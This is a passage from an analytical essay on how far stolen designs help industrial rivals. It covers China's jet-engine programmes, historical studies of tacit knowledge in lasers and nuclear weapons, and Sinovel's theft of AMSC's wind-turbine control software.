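Even the original maker cannot know at the start how an engine will wear. In *CFM secures certification LEAP-1B durability upgrades* (2026), CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, announced new high-pressure turbine parts for an airliner engine that had been in service for a decade. CFM expects the parts to double the time the engine can stay on the aircraft in hot, harsh places such as India. A thief who had taken every file on the engine when it entered service would have lacked that decade of airline experience.

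Small shortfalls in cooling or materials have a large effect on engine life. By rough engineering rules, each extra 15 to 30°C in the metal halves the time a blade can bear a given load before it has stretched too far. If a blade runs T degrees hotter than intended, and h degrees halve its life, then

life = intended life × (1/2)^(T/h)

If every extra 20°C halves a blade's life (h = 20°C), a blade that runs 40°C too hot lasts a quarter as long, and one that runs 66°C too hot lasts about a tenth as long. An engine maker with slightly worse blades can therefore still reach full thrust if the customer accepts a much shorter blade life.

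### Russian engines and the WS-10

China started work on the WS-10, a fighter engine, in the late 1980s. The Soviet Union had refused to sell China weapons for decades, but after 1991 Russia needed the money and began selling them. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014) describes a licensing deal, reportedly worth $2.5 billion, for China to assemble 200 Russian Su-27 fighters from kits. Halfway through the deal, China unveiled a fighter that looked exactly like the Su-27 and presented it as Chinese, and Russia cancelled the licence.

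By then Russia had supplied whole assembly lines, and Russian specialists had worked as advisers in Chinese factories. China also had the AL-31F, the Su-27's engine, to study. 19FortyFive reports that the WS-10 drew partly on the AL-31's maintenance and technical documents.

The early WS-10s were unreliable. Press reports from around 2009 said they needed servicing after about 30 hours, compared with 400 for the Russian AL-31F. Those numbers are hard to check, but the air force's purchases suggest it doubted the WS-10. China bought four AL-31Fs in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011, according to Holderness and colleagues. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) notes that Russia preferred selling complete aircraft to selling engines alone. It sold the engines anyway, so its control over the supply did not ground Chinese fighters.

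The WS-10 replaced Russian engines in new fighters around 2020. Janes (2021) dates the change on the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, to about September 2019. Janes also reports that J-10 fighters used the WS-10 from 2020, and took the engine's later use on carrier aircraft as a sign that it had matured. The J-10 is better evidence of that because it has only one engine, so a failure in flight usually means losing the aircraft. Gilli and Gilli say in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

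American engines still last far longer than Chinese ones. Steve Russell, who runs GE Aerospace's advanced projects unit, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines run for hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones for thousands, FlightGlobal reported. Holderness and colleagues had earlier put the life of Chinese engines at best at a quarter of that of Western ones. Russell had little reason to play down Chinese progress, since his company was seeking Pentagon money for its next engines, and he did say the Chinese were catching up.

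### The WS-15 reaches production

China began developing the more powerful WS-15 in the late 1990s and intended it for the J-20 from the start. But China's engine industry was well behind the rest of its aerospace industry, so it put the J-20 into service with a weaker engine first, as The Diplomat's *China's J-20 Gets Another Upgrade* (2023) explains. The J-20 flew with Russian engines, then with the WS-10.

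The WS-15 took longer than officials had promised. In 2017 state television said it would be in wide use by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China’s W-15 engine to power J-20 stealth fighter jet nearing completion?* It first flew on a J-20 in 2022. Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* reported that an official of the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC), the state engine group, said in March 2023 that the engine was ready for mass production.

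Outsiders first saw good evidence of that almost three years later. On 24 January 2026, the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of an upgraded J-20A in the yellow primer of a newly built aircraft. Its exhausts matched the WS-15's, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. In March, EurAsian Times (2026) described footage of at least three such aircraft, apparently being tested before delivery. The WS-15 has therefore reached production, but China has not published how many it has made or how long they last.

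China is repeating the approach with its next stealth fighter, the J-35, which uses an updated older engine while engineers finish the WS-19. It has also developed a larger engine, the WS-20, to replace the Russian engines on the Y-20 military transport. Janes' *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service* judged it ready for use.

### Spying on Western engine makers

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, approached experts at Western aerospace companies. CENJOWS's *Chinese Aero Engines* (2019) recounts that Belgium extradited him to the United States in October 2018 to face charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from an Ohio aviation company. The company was GE's aviation business. A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

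Xu wanted the experts to hand over manufacturing data and also to talk to Chinese engineers. This suggests the people he worked for knew they lacked tacit knowledge as well as documents.

One of GE's own employees, Xiaoqing Zheng, also conspired to steal its turbine technology. A court convicted him in 2022, and he received two years in prison. According to Holderness and colleagues, the secrets concerned turbine seals. Roll Call's *Report underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) covers an investigation that linked both hacking and theft by insiders to the C919, China's new airliner, and to its engine.

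Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had not made its engine industry self-sufficient with the stolen information. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who thought that many Chinese engineers and production managers lacked know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised work. But they wrote a few years before the WS-15 reached production, and outsiders can't see which stolen files a Chinese factory has used.

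Lewis gives espionage more credit. He points out that hackers broke into databases that recorded how Western weapons makers had changed their designs, solved production problems and tested the results. Such records contain some of the know-how missing from drawings. He thinks the records became more useful as Chinese engineers gained the training to understand them.

Lewis believes that without spying, China would have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter. China was stealing secrets about both airframes and engines, but the fighter's airframe came much sooner than its engine. The J-20 first flew in 2011, about 15 years before aircraft with the WS-15 engine came off the production line. Stolen information probably helped more with the airframe, though Western companies may also have guarded their engine secrets better.

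Copying may even have slowed China's engine development. In 2017, Chinese analysts blamed the country's lag on a strategy of imitating foreign products instead of gradually building up its own knowledge. Lewis also suspects that theft discourages original work to some degree.

### The C919 and the 2025 suspension

The C919 entered airline service in May 2023 with CFM's LEAP-1C engine. In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Trump administration suspended exports to China of aircraft engines, including the LEAP-1C, and related technology. It lifted the suspension in early July as part of a truce.

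The suspension was too short to show what a long embargo would do. Aircraft already in service could keep flying as long as they had spare parts, but COMAC, the state company that builds the C919, had no other engine for new ones. It could not simply buy a different engine. 于 (2026) explains in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that changing the engine of a certified airliner counts as a major design change. The manufacturer has to check the aircraft's structure, aerodynamics and flight controls again.

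American officials have continued to use this dependence. The Commerce Department slowed licences for aircraft parts and limited shipments to COMAC to keep it from stockpiling them, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*. COMAC's deliveries fell by 35% in 2026. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* attributes this largely to tighter access to Western engines and electronics, but adds that COMAC's programmes are still maturing. Airlines had ordered more than 1,000 C919s, and by the end of September 2026 COMAC had delivered 43.

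China also has leverage through its controls on rare earths. Companies that make heat-resistant coatings for jet engines were still struggling with these controls in October 2026. If the United States imposed a long embargo on engines, China would probably tighten them, and this risk makes it harder for the United States to use engines as a chokepoint.

Washington also can't be sure that its allies would join in. *COMAC* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, proposes working with allies such as Britain to deny COMAC foreign engines. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) warns that allied firms would take over much of the business if the United States acted alone in restricting aerospace sales. This objection is weaker in the short run for the C919's engine, because COMAC would need years to certify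 a replacement from any supplier.

China's own replacement is the CJ-1000A. By late 2026 it had completed most of its certification tests, which cover high altitude, ice, water and bird strikes, and an official source expected approval in 2027 or 2028. Flight trials on the C919 would follow. *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) reports that analysts expect mass production around 2030. Even that may be too early, since an industry source had already told Perrett, in *AECC Aiming To Certify C919 Engine In 2027*, that further delays were probable. The engine is meant to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but no airline has yet tested it in service.

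An air force can tolerate short-lived engines much more easily than an airline can. In the first nine months of 2026, each C919 flew an average of 6.5 hours a day, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). At that rate, an engine that needed an overhaul every 500 hours would have to come off the aircraft after 11 weeks. A fighter flying 200 hours a year with the same engine could go two and a half years between overhauls. An air force can also buy spare engines and accept the cost, whereas an airline would lose money while its aircraft were grounded.

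### How long China depended on others

The table shows how long China has taken to replace each kind of foreign engine. The starting dates are approximate, and the last row is a forecast.

| Engine | Work began | Chinese engine available | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WS-9 (Spey) | 1975 | 2009 or 2013 | 34–38 |
| WS-10, for most fighters | Late 1980s | About 2020 | Just over 30 |
| WS-15, for the J-20 | Late 1990s | 2026 | Nearly 30 |
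| CJ-1000A, for the C919 | About 2010 | About 2030 | About 20 |

The CJ-1000A may take the least time to develop, even though airliner engines have to last longest. Its designers started two decades after the WS-10's and could use what Chinese industry had learned in the meantime. The late start is also partly why the C919 still depends on engines from CFM.

*Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* (Japi, 2026) argues that China has tried and failed for some fifty years to match Western engines. That is a fair judgement of engine quality, but foreign suppliers can no longer stop China from building fighters by withholding engines, even if Chinese engines wear out sooner.

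Practice over many years seems to have contributed most to that change. With the Spey, China had the design, machines and teachers from the beginning and still took more than three decades, though it lost some of those years because it had no suitable aircraft for the engine. China paid for this practice by keeping several engine projects going at once and building enough fighters to give its factories steady work. But Holderness and colleagues think a lack of technical knowledge held China back more than a lack of resources, so more money alone would probably not have produced good engines much sooner.

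China's willingness to accept a short engine life was probably the next most important factor. It let the air force stop relying on Russian engines around 2020, though it didn't lead to better blades. If fighters had needed engines that lasted as long as American ones, China might still be buying them abroad.

Foreign specialists helped, but the evidence suggests they played a smaller part. Russian advisers worked in the fighter factories, and Western aircraft companies taught Chinese workers to machine, weld and assemble to the companies' standards. But China had foreign teachers from 1975 onwards and still progressed slowly.

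China could also buy most of the machines it needed. When Holderness and colleagues wrote, Chinese engine makers still imported their most complex machine tools, which cut metal along five or seven axes, from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. CoCom had tried to keep such tools from the Soviet Union. A similar embargo on China might have prolonged its dependence on Russian engines, but all the supplier countries would have had to agree to it.

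## Research on why documents alone were not enough, 1964–2019

China got the drawings for the Spey engine in 1975 but needed more than 30 years to make the whole engine on its own. By 1975, researchers in the United States and Britain had already begun to study how much written information helps someone build something, starting with a nuclear bomb.

### Three physicists design a bomb on paper

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a bomb using only published information. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), two young physicists agreed to spend half their time on the problem, and a third joined them full time in 1965. All three had just finished doctorates in other branches of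 physics and knew little even about reactors.

The physicists could read anything that was not secret. They could also request calculations and experiments from the laboratory, but only in writing, so that nobody would reveal a secret through a facial expression. The staff who answered were not to volunteer anything. The physicists came to think that finding the right questions was a major part of the problem.

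They submitted their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent on the final report and other documents. In April 1967 the laboratory told them to assume that it had tested the device, and gave them the results. It counted the design as a success, though the details are still secret.

If three beginners could do this, a stolen design would have saved a government of the 1960s fairly little. But the laboratory had excluded engineering, fabrication, and the production of plutonium or enriched uranium from the experiment, so the physicists never had to cast a part or make two parts fit. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a nuclear programme needs. The experiment tested only the first two items, physicists and computing power. The others are chemists, processing plants,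 specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions that can run a large construction project.

### Copying a laser

A laser is a better test of whether written instructions are enough, because a laboratory can build one without a reactor or a mine. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory already had, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

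In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build the same type of laser. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with one. Two scientists said they had tried and failed to learn from a middleman who had all the details but had never built the laser.

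Some of the difficulty came from ordinary secrecy. The early articles were meant to prove who had been first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article never contains enough for a reader to repeat the work. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A thief with a laboratory's private files could have learned much of what was withheld.

The files would not have helped with what the builders themselves didn't know. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that nobody at the time thought important. Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. The laboratory that received the equations could not make the electrodes and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group made working electrodes by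 filing them roughly by hand, and an American group made theirs from lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins acknowledged that his field suited his argument unusually well, because the laser was so new that few scientists had learned the necessary skills during their training. Written instructions were also improving. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but its American readers still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins did not rule out that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

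### What weapons designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that designers learn much of their skill from one another. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense, because a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work. Disarmament researchers still use the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

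Some of the evidence came from interviews with American weapons designers, which MacKenzie quotes at length in *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s the designers had programs of up to a million lines and some of the world's fastest computers, but they still considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured force of an explosion. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about 50 good designers. Another had tried to write everything down in a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

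These designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and one argument against it was the need to keep up their skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even the few who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

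The history of the weapons programmes is less open to that suspicion. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory's technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from purifying plutonium on the site, but much of the rest came from practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

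Britain had a better start than any country working from stolen designs, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote a manual for the American bomb from memory. They still needed five years to test a British bomb, longer than the original had taken, and they changed the design twice. None of them had seen every part of the work at Los Alamos, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it.

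The Livermore laboratory is an even closer test of whether documents were enough, because it could use American stocks of bomb material. It opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and the two laboratories got on badly. Its first three tests, in 1953 and 1954, failed or fell far short of expectations, and it had no successful test until March 1955. However, it had deliberately tried new designs instead of copying old ones, which made failure more likely. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their argument.

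They also concede that in most countries nobody can separate the time spent on design from the time spent making bomb material. The Soviet dates make this partly possible. A few Soviet scientists received Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb in the second half of 1945, but KB-11, the design bureau set up the next year, did not solve the last design problems until January 1949. The Soviet project started with a workable design on paper, roughly what the three Livermore physicists had produced, and still needed more than three years to turn it into working parts. The shortage of plutonium can't explain most of that time, though Soviet engineers also spent some of it checking that the description was not a trick.

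Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that programmes such as the Soviet and Iraqi ones achieved less than their budgets would suggest, mainly because of how governments organised and managed them. Skill grows when people work together for years and talk freely. Secrecy slows a programme down because it splits people into groups that may not discuss their work.

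### Fogbank

Even the original maker can forget how to make something. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was preparing to refurbish the W76, which submarines carry. It needed a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

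The NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory. The factory opened about a year late, which halved that time, and in March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them soon enough, so the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. These problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready.

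The eventual explanation resembles Collins's story of the transformer. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which summarises a Los Alamos journal article, the new process made Fogbank purer than the old one had. The warhead needed one of the old impurities, so the engineers had to put it back. They evidently could not tell from the surviving records that the impurity mattered.

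The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the same audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. Much of the evidence supports that reading. The NNSA had set an unrealistic schedule, moved money away from the pilot plant and argued with its contractor over safety rules, and GAO observed that the factory's delay almost exactly matched the warhead's. But the schedule mattered so much because the agency had to relearn how to make Fogbank. The loss was not permanent. In a statement carried by the Center, the NNSA said that it had solved every problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

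Fogbank is weaker evidence that stolen documents are not enough, because the NNSA had few documents to work from. A thief with a complete set of records from the 1980s might have done better than the agency.

### Why complexity makes copying harder

In a 2019 article on China's fighters, Gilli and Gilli set out to explain why imitation has become harder since the late nineteenth century. Their core argument is that if some knowledge always stays out of the documents, a more complicated product should leave more of it out. Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady that a modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components and a tiny mistake in one of them can be catastrophic. His examples include engine cooling holes with slightly the wrong diameter and a little too much chloroform in the water that rinses a new weld.

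Parts also affect each other. A perfectly made component may corrode early because of the metal next to it. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such possibilities multiply. A product with n parts has

n × (n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts. That comes to about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 parts and about 50 million for 10,000, so ten times as many parts make a hundred times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do, and much of what they find stays with the people who did the work. Andrea Gilli argues that this knowledge is now spread over so many people that kidnapping one key engineer, as in action films, would no longer be enough.

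In "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli compared Imperial Germany's battleships with China's stealth fighters because both countries were rising powers trying to match the most important weapon of their day. If globalisation and hacking help imitators, China should have had an easier time than Germany, because it had huge foreign investment and trade as well as spies. They judged that Germany had caught up but that China still had not by 2019.

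Mauro Gilli said it is much better to have a foreign design than not to have it. But a stolen design may be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, or omit how to produce a material and fit the parts together. He thinks most accounts have greatly exaggerated how much hacking helps a country build advanced weapons.

The Soviet copies described earlier fit this pattern. Soviet engineers took about three years to copy the B-29 and the Nene, and five to eight to copy American computers and chips. The comparison of Germany with China is harder to interpret because the two cases differed in more than complexity. Imperial Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries when it began its battleships. China was much further behind when it started its modern engine programmes in the 1980s, which may explain some of its difficulty. The effects of complexity and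 starting point would be easier to separate if a country such as Japan or Germany tried to copy a stealth fighter today.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied in the 2019 exchange. According to Andrea Gilli, engineers, company managers and military staff had largely agreed with the article, and most of the criticism came from political scientists. Their most common objection was that a government that wants something badly enough will find a way. Mauro Gilli answered that some production skills take a very long time to learn, however much a government wants them. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engine still exploded in ground tests for reasons its engineers could not find.

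Seven years later new Chinese fighters were coming off the production line with the WS-15. This is consistent with the brothers' view that imitation had become much harder but not impossible, and that some countries might catch up with time. Their argument explains a delay, here of nearly 30 years, but gives the owner of a design no reason to expect a permanent lead. Political will matters more than Mauro Gilli's answer suggests, because a government that keeps paying for decades gains the experience that he says nobody can rush.

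### Ways around missing skill

A rival can obtain skill by hiring the people who have it. Of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long stay. Iraq's centrifuge programme made little progress until German engineers joined it, and Chinese memory chip makers later hired engineers from Samsung. One experienced visitor could teach a laboratory to build a laser, but a rival would need to hire a whole team to make a product that depends on hundreds of specialists, which is slower and harder to hide.

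Machines that anyone can buy also replace some skill. At Los Alamos, rooms of people with mechanical calculators worked through sums that an ordinary computer could later do in moments. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that buying such machines makes a bomb easier to develop. But Iraq bought more good equipment than most, and was still learning to use some of it when it was defeated in 1991. Andrea Gilli similarly expected 3D printing, which puts technical details into a file and relies on standard machines, to help imitators with some components but not with whole engines or radars.

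These studies give little reason to expect delay when the stolen thing already works. One British laboratory tried to build the laser in Collins's study, failed, and bought a working one from a Canadian firm without ever learning what it had done wrong. Software is even easier to acquire in working form, because a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Anyone with the finished program and the right computer can run it without the skills of the people who wrote it.

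## Sinovel and stolen code that ran at once, 2011–2018

When Sinovel stole source code from the American company AMSC in 2011, it already had wind turbines that could run the code. In 2010 Sinovel was the largest turbine maker in China, with roughly 23% of the Chinese market, and the second largest in the world (Wang, 2011, *AMSC sues Sinovel over breach of contract and IP infringement*). It made the turbines but bought their control electronics from AMSC. AMSC depended on the arrangement even more, since Sinovel supplied about 70% of its revenue in fiscal 2009.

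AMSC knew that a Chinese customer might copy its technology. *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012) describes the precautions of Daniel McGahn, the executive who had built up AMSC's business in China. The company made its most sensitive components in the United States and shipped them to Asia. It kept the source code of its control software in Klagenfurt, Austria, on a server that nobody could reach from the internet.

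### What the software did

AMSC's software ran on two devices in each turbine. One was a small industrial computer, the *programmable logic controller*, which among other things turned the turbine to face the wind and set the angle of the blades. The other was a power converter, the PM3000, which helped match the turbine's electricity to the grid. Both worked with AMSC's software for *low-voltage ride-through*, which keeps a turbine connected when the grid voltage dips briefly.

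Even a tree falling on a power line can cause such a dip. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so if the voltage drops to a fifth of its normal level, a turbine needs five times the current to deliver the same power. Its electronics can't carry that much, and a turbine without ride-through protects itself by disconnecting. If hundreds of turbines disconnect together, the grid loses their power when its voltage is already low. In April 2011, Chinese wind farms with 1,346 turbines shut down suddenly and disrupted the grids of two provinces. Ride-through software limits the current during the dip and restores the turbine's output as the voltage recovers.

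China's main grid company began requiring this ability in 2009, and the National Energy Administration adopted the policy in 2011. Proposed rules would also have made owners upgrade turbines already installed. All of Sinovel's existing 1.5-megawatt turbines used AMSC electronics, so AMSC expected Sinovel to come to it for the upgrades.

Sinovel also had a financial motive. The price of a 1.5-megawatt turbine in China had fallen by about 40%, but Sinovel's contracts fixed what it paid AMSC, so the share of a Sinovel turbine's cost that went to AMSC's products rose from about 12% in 2008 to 18% in 2011. Sinovel was probably not short of cash, since it raised $1.4 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in January 2011, according to Cleantech Group's company database.

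### From the download to running turbines

In 2010 Sinovel began recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer who headed the automation department of AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. He was unhappy because AMSC had moved him to customer service. Sinovel offered him $1.7 million over six years, about twice his salary. CleanTechies, summarising the American indictment, says the contract made him appear to work for a turbine blade maker. According to PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*, Sinovel paid him only $20,000 in the end.

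On 7 March 2011 Karabasevic secretly downloaded the PM3000's source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Later that month Sinovel refused a delivery of AMSC parts. AMSC (2011), which did not yet know about the theft, told investors that Sinovel probably wanted to use up its inventory first. AMSC's shares lost 40% of their value in a day.

In May, Karabasevic spent five days adapting the controller code in a Beijing apartment Sinovel had found for him, then went to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test it. Eco-Business' *China’s Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets* reports that when Su Liying, a Sinovel manager, complained of error messages, Karabasevic changed the code to remove them. Sinovel also ran a successful test with a dip in voltage, and one of its employees later told him the success was "all because of you".

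| Date in 2011 | Event | Days since the download |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Karabasevic downloads the converter's source code | 0 |
| 31 March | Sinovel refuses AMSC's delivery | 24 |
| 10 May | Karabasevic starts adapting the controller code in Beijing | 64 |
| 2 June | Log files show altered code going onto a turbine | 87 |
| July | AMSC's date for stolen code in more than 1,000 turbines | About 120 |

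The delay to first unit was therefore less than three months, and the code had probably run in test turbines in May. The delay may have been even shorter for the controller code. *Chinese Firm Stole Turbine Code From US Company* (2014) reprints a newspaper report quoting an Austrian prosecutor, who said that Karabasevic had downloaded AMSC software in April and sent it to Sinovel from his Gmail account.

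The figure of 1,000 turbines is less certain because it comes from a court filing in one of the cases in which AMSC sought a total of $1.2 billion from Sinovel. If it is right, Sinovel went from its first working copy to large-scale use within weeks. Soviet chip factories and Chinese engine makers had needed years for that step because they had to manufacture every unit, while Sinovel only had to load a file onto each turbine.

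Like the laser builders in Collins's study, Sinovel hired someone who already knew how to make the technology work. But its own engineers had already decrypted an older version of AMSC's program, and Karabasevic only had to adapt software he knew well. Without him, they might have needed some more months. Writing equivalent software from scratch would have taken longer. Melanie Hart, in the Center for American Progress' *Criminal Charges Mark New Phase*, thought Sinovel would have needed years to develop the components it was buying from AMSC.

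### What AMSC could still withhold

Once Sinovel had the code, AMSC could not stop it from using the turbines already in the field. Those turbines contained controllers and converters that Sinovel had bought from AMSC, and copying the software cost almost nothing.

New turbines needed new converters, and AMSC could have refused to sell those. But Sinovel had prepared for this in 2010, when its president, Han Junliang, helped set up Dalian Guotong Electric, in which Sinovel held 20%. In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened a Sinovel turbine and found that a Guotong converter, nearly identical to AMSC's, had replaced the original. It was running the older AMSC software that Sinovel had decrypted. In North American Windpower's *AMSC Charges Sinovel With IP Infringement In China*, McGahn said the source code could also let Sinovel use converters from other manufacturers. Converters were not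 a chokepoint, because several firms could make them.

AMSC's remaining protection was in the software itself. It had encrypted the ride-through program and set trial copies to stop working after two weeks, but the modified version bypassed both. AMSC discovered the theft after its technicians climbed a turbine in the Gobi Desert in June 2011 to find out why it was still turning after its trial period had ended, and sent a copy of the turbine's software to Klagenfurt for analysis.

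### Sinovel's denials and the American trial

Sinovel denied the accusations, telling Greentech Media that it had never bought secrets from an AMSC employee and that over 800 engineers had worked on its technology for more than five years. It said it had stopped paying AMSC because the products did not meet the grid company's requirements, and that it had asked for an upgrade years earlier without getting one. It also filed its own claims in China for $207 million, partly over defective equipment.

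The complaint about slow upgrades may have been partly true. The grid company's requirement dated from 2009, and AMSC was still testing new control software in Sinovel's turbines in 2011. But a late upgrade would not explain how Sinovel got AMSC's source code. Karabasevic confessed, and in September 2011 an Austrian court sentenced him to a year in jail and two years' probation.

Sinovel then supplied four turbines to the Massachusetts towns of Charlestown, Fairhaven and Scituate, one of them near AMSC's headquarters. FBI agents searched the turbines in March, May and December 2012 and found the pirated software. The companies that had built the sites cooperated with the investigation.

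A grand jury indicted Sinovel, Karabasevic and two Sinovel managers in June 2013. Sinovel objected that prosecutors had delivered the summons only to its American subsidiary, which had closed in early July 2013. In January 2018, after an 11-day trial, a jury in Wisconsin convicted the company of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that Sinovel had used a stock exchange filing that month to repeat its complaint about AMSC's products.

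By then AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in share value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Its quarterly revenue had fallen from $97.2 million to $9.1 million within a year. When prosecutors brought the charges, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin with Theft* listed possible fines of up to twice the loss on each count. In July 2018 the court put the loss at more than $550 million but fined Sinovel $1.5 million, which the department called the statutory maximum.

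Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, and AMSC received the last instalment that December. The settlement was smaller than Sinovel's old debt. According to the indictment, Sinovel had owed AMSC more than $100 million for goods and services already delivered, and had promised to buy over $700 million more. It is unclear how much Sinovel saved overall, because it still had to obtain converters and other parts.

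### What the theft did not buy

The settlement licensed Sinovel to use some of AMSC's software, and the terms in AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) show what Sinovel still lacked. Sinovel may use and modify three named versions of the controller software, including C12 1.4.3, the version that Karabasevic had upgraded for it in 2011. It may also use one version of the converter software, but only as object code, the compiled form that a machine can run and people cannot easily change. AMSC promised no later versions and gave no warranty, and Sinovel had to provide technical support to its own customers.

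A thief with source code and good programmers can write updates without the original supplier, but Sinovel seems to have kept looking for outside help. Cleantech Group lists an April 2012 agreement with Mita-Teknik, a maker of turbine controls, for Sinovel's 1.5- and 3-megawatt turbines. The entry is too short to show what Mita-Teknik supplied.

The theft did not bring Sinovel lasting success. The company lost money in 2012 and 2013, made a profit in 2014, and lost money again in 2015. In spring 2020 its shares closed below 1 yuan for 20 trading days in a row, which was enough for the Shanghai Stock Exchange to delist it under the exchange's rules. Sinovel's notice to shareholders gave 2 July 2020 as the delisting date.

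The trade publication Recharge blames the long legal battle with AMSC for wrecking Sinovel's ambitions. The dispute did make exports harder. Sinovel's first major foreign deal, with an Irish developer, stalled after AMSC made the theft public, and AMSC threatened to sue wherever Sinovel sold turbines with the stolen code.

Sinovel was already in trouble at home before the theft. At the end of 2010 it had $1.7 billion in unsold stock, and its customers owed it $2 billion. China had more than 80 turbine makers in a market that analysts thought could support about ten. Sinovel attributed its 2013 loss to fewer installations, delayed orders and late payments, and its 2015 loss to falling sales and rising operation and maintenance costs. Losing AMSC's support may have added to those maintenance costs, but ageing turbines cost more to maintain anyway, and there is no sign that the stolen software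 failed. Overcapacity was probably the main cause of the decline, and the legal battle made it harder for Sinovel to compensate by selling abroad.

The software was so useful to Sinovel because it was finished and made for machines the company already owned. A company with the same files but no turbines would have had to build a wind business first, and a turbine maker that used different converters would have had to rewrite much of the code. The value of stolen ready-to-run code, like that of stolen model weights, depends on how many suitable machines the thief has or can get.

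## Two Chinese memory makers and copied DRAM technology, 2016–2026

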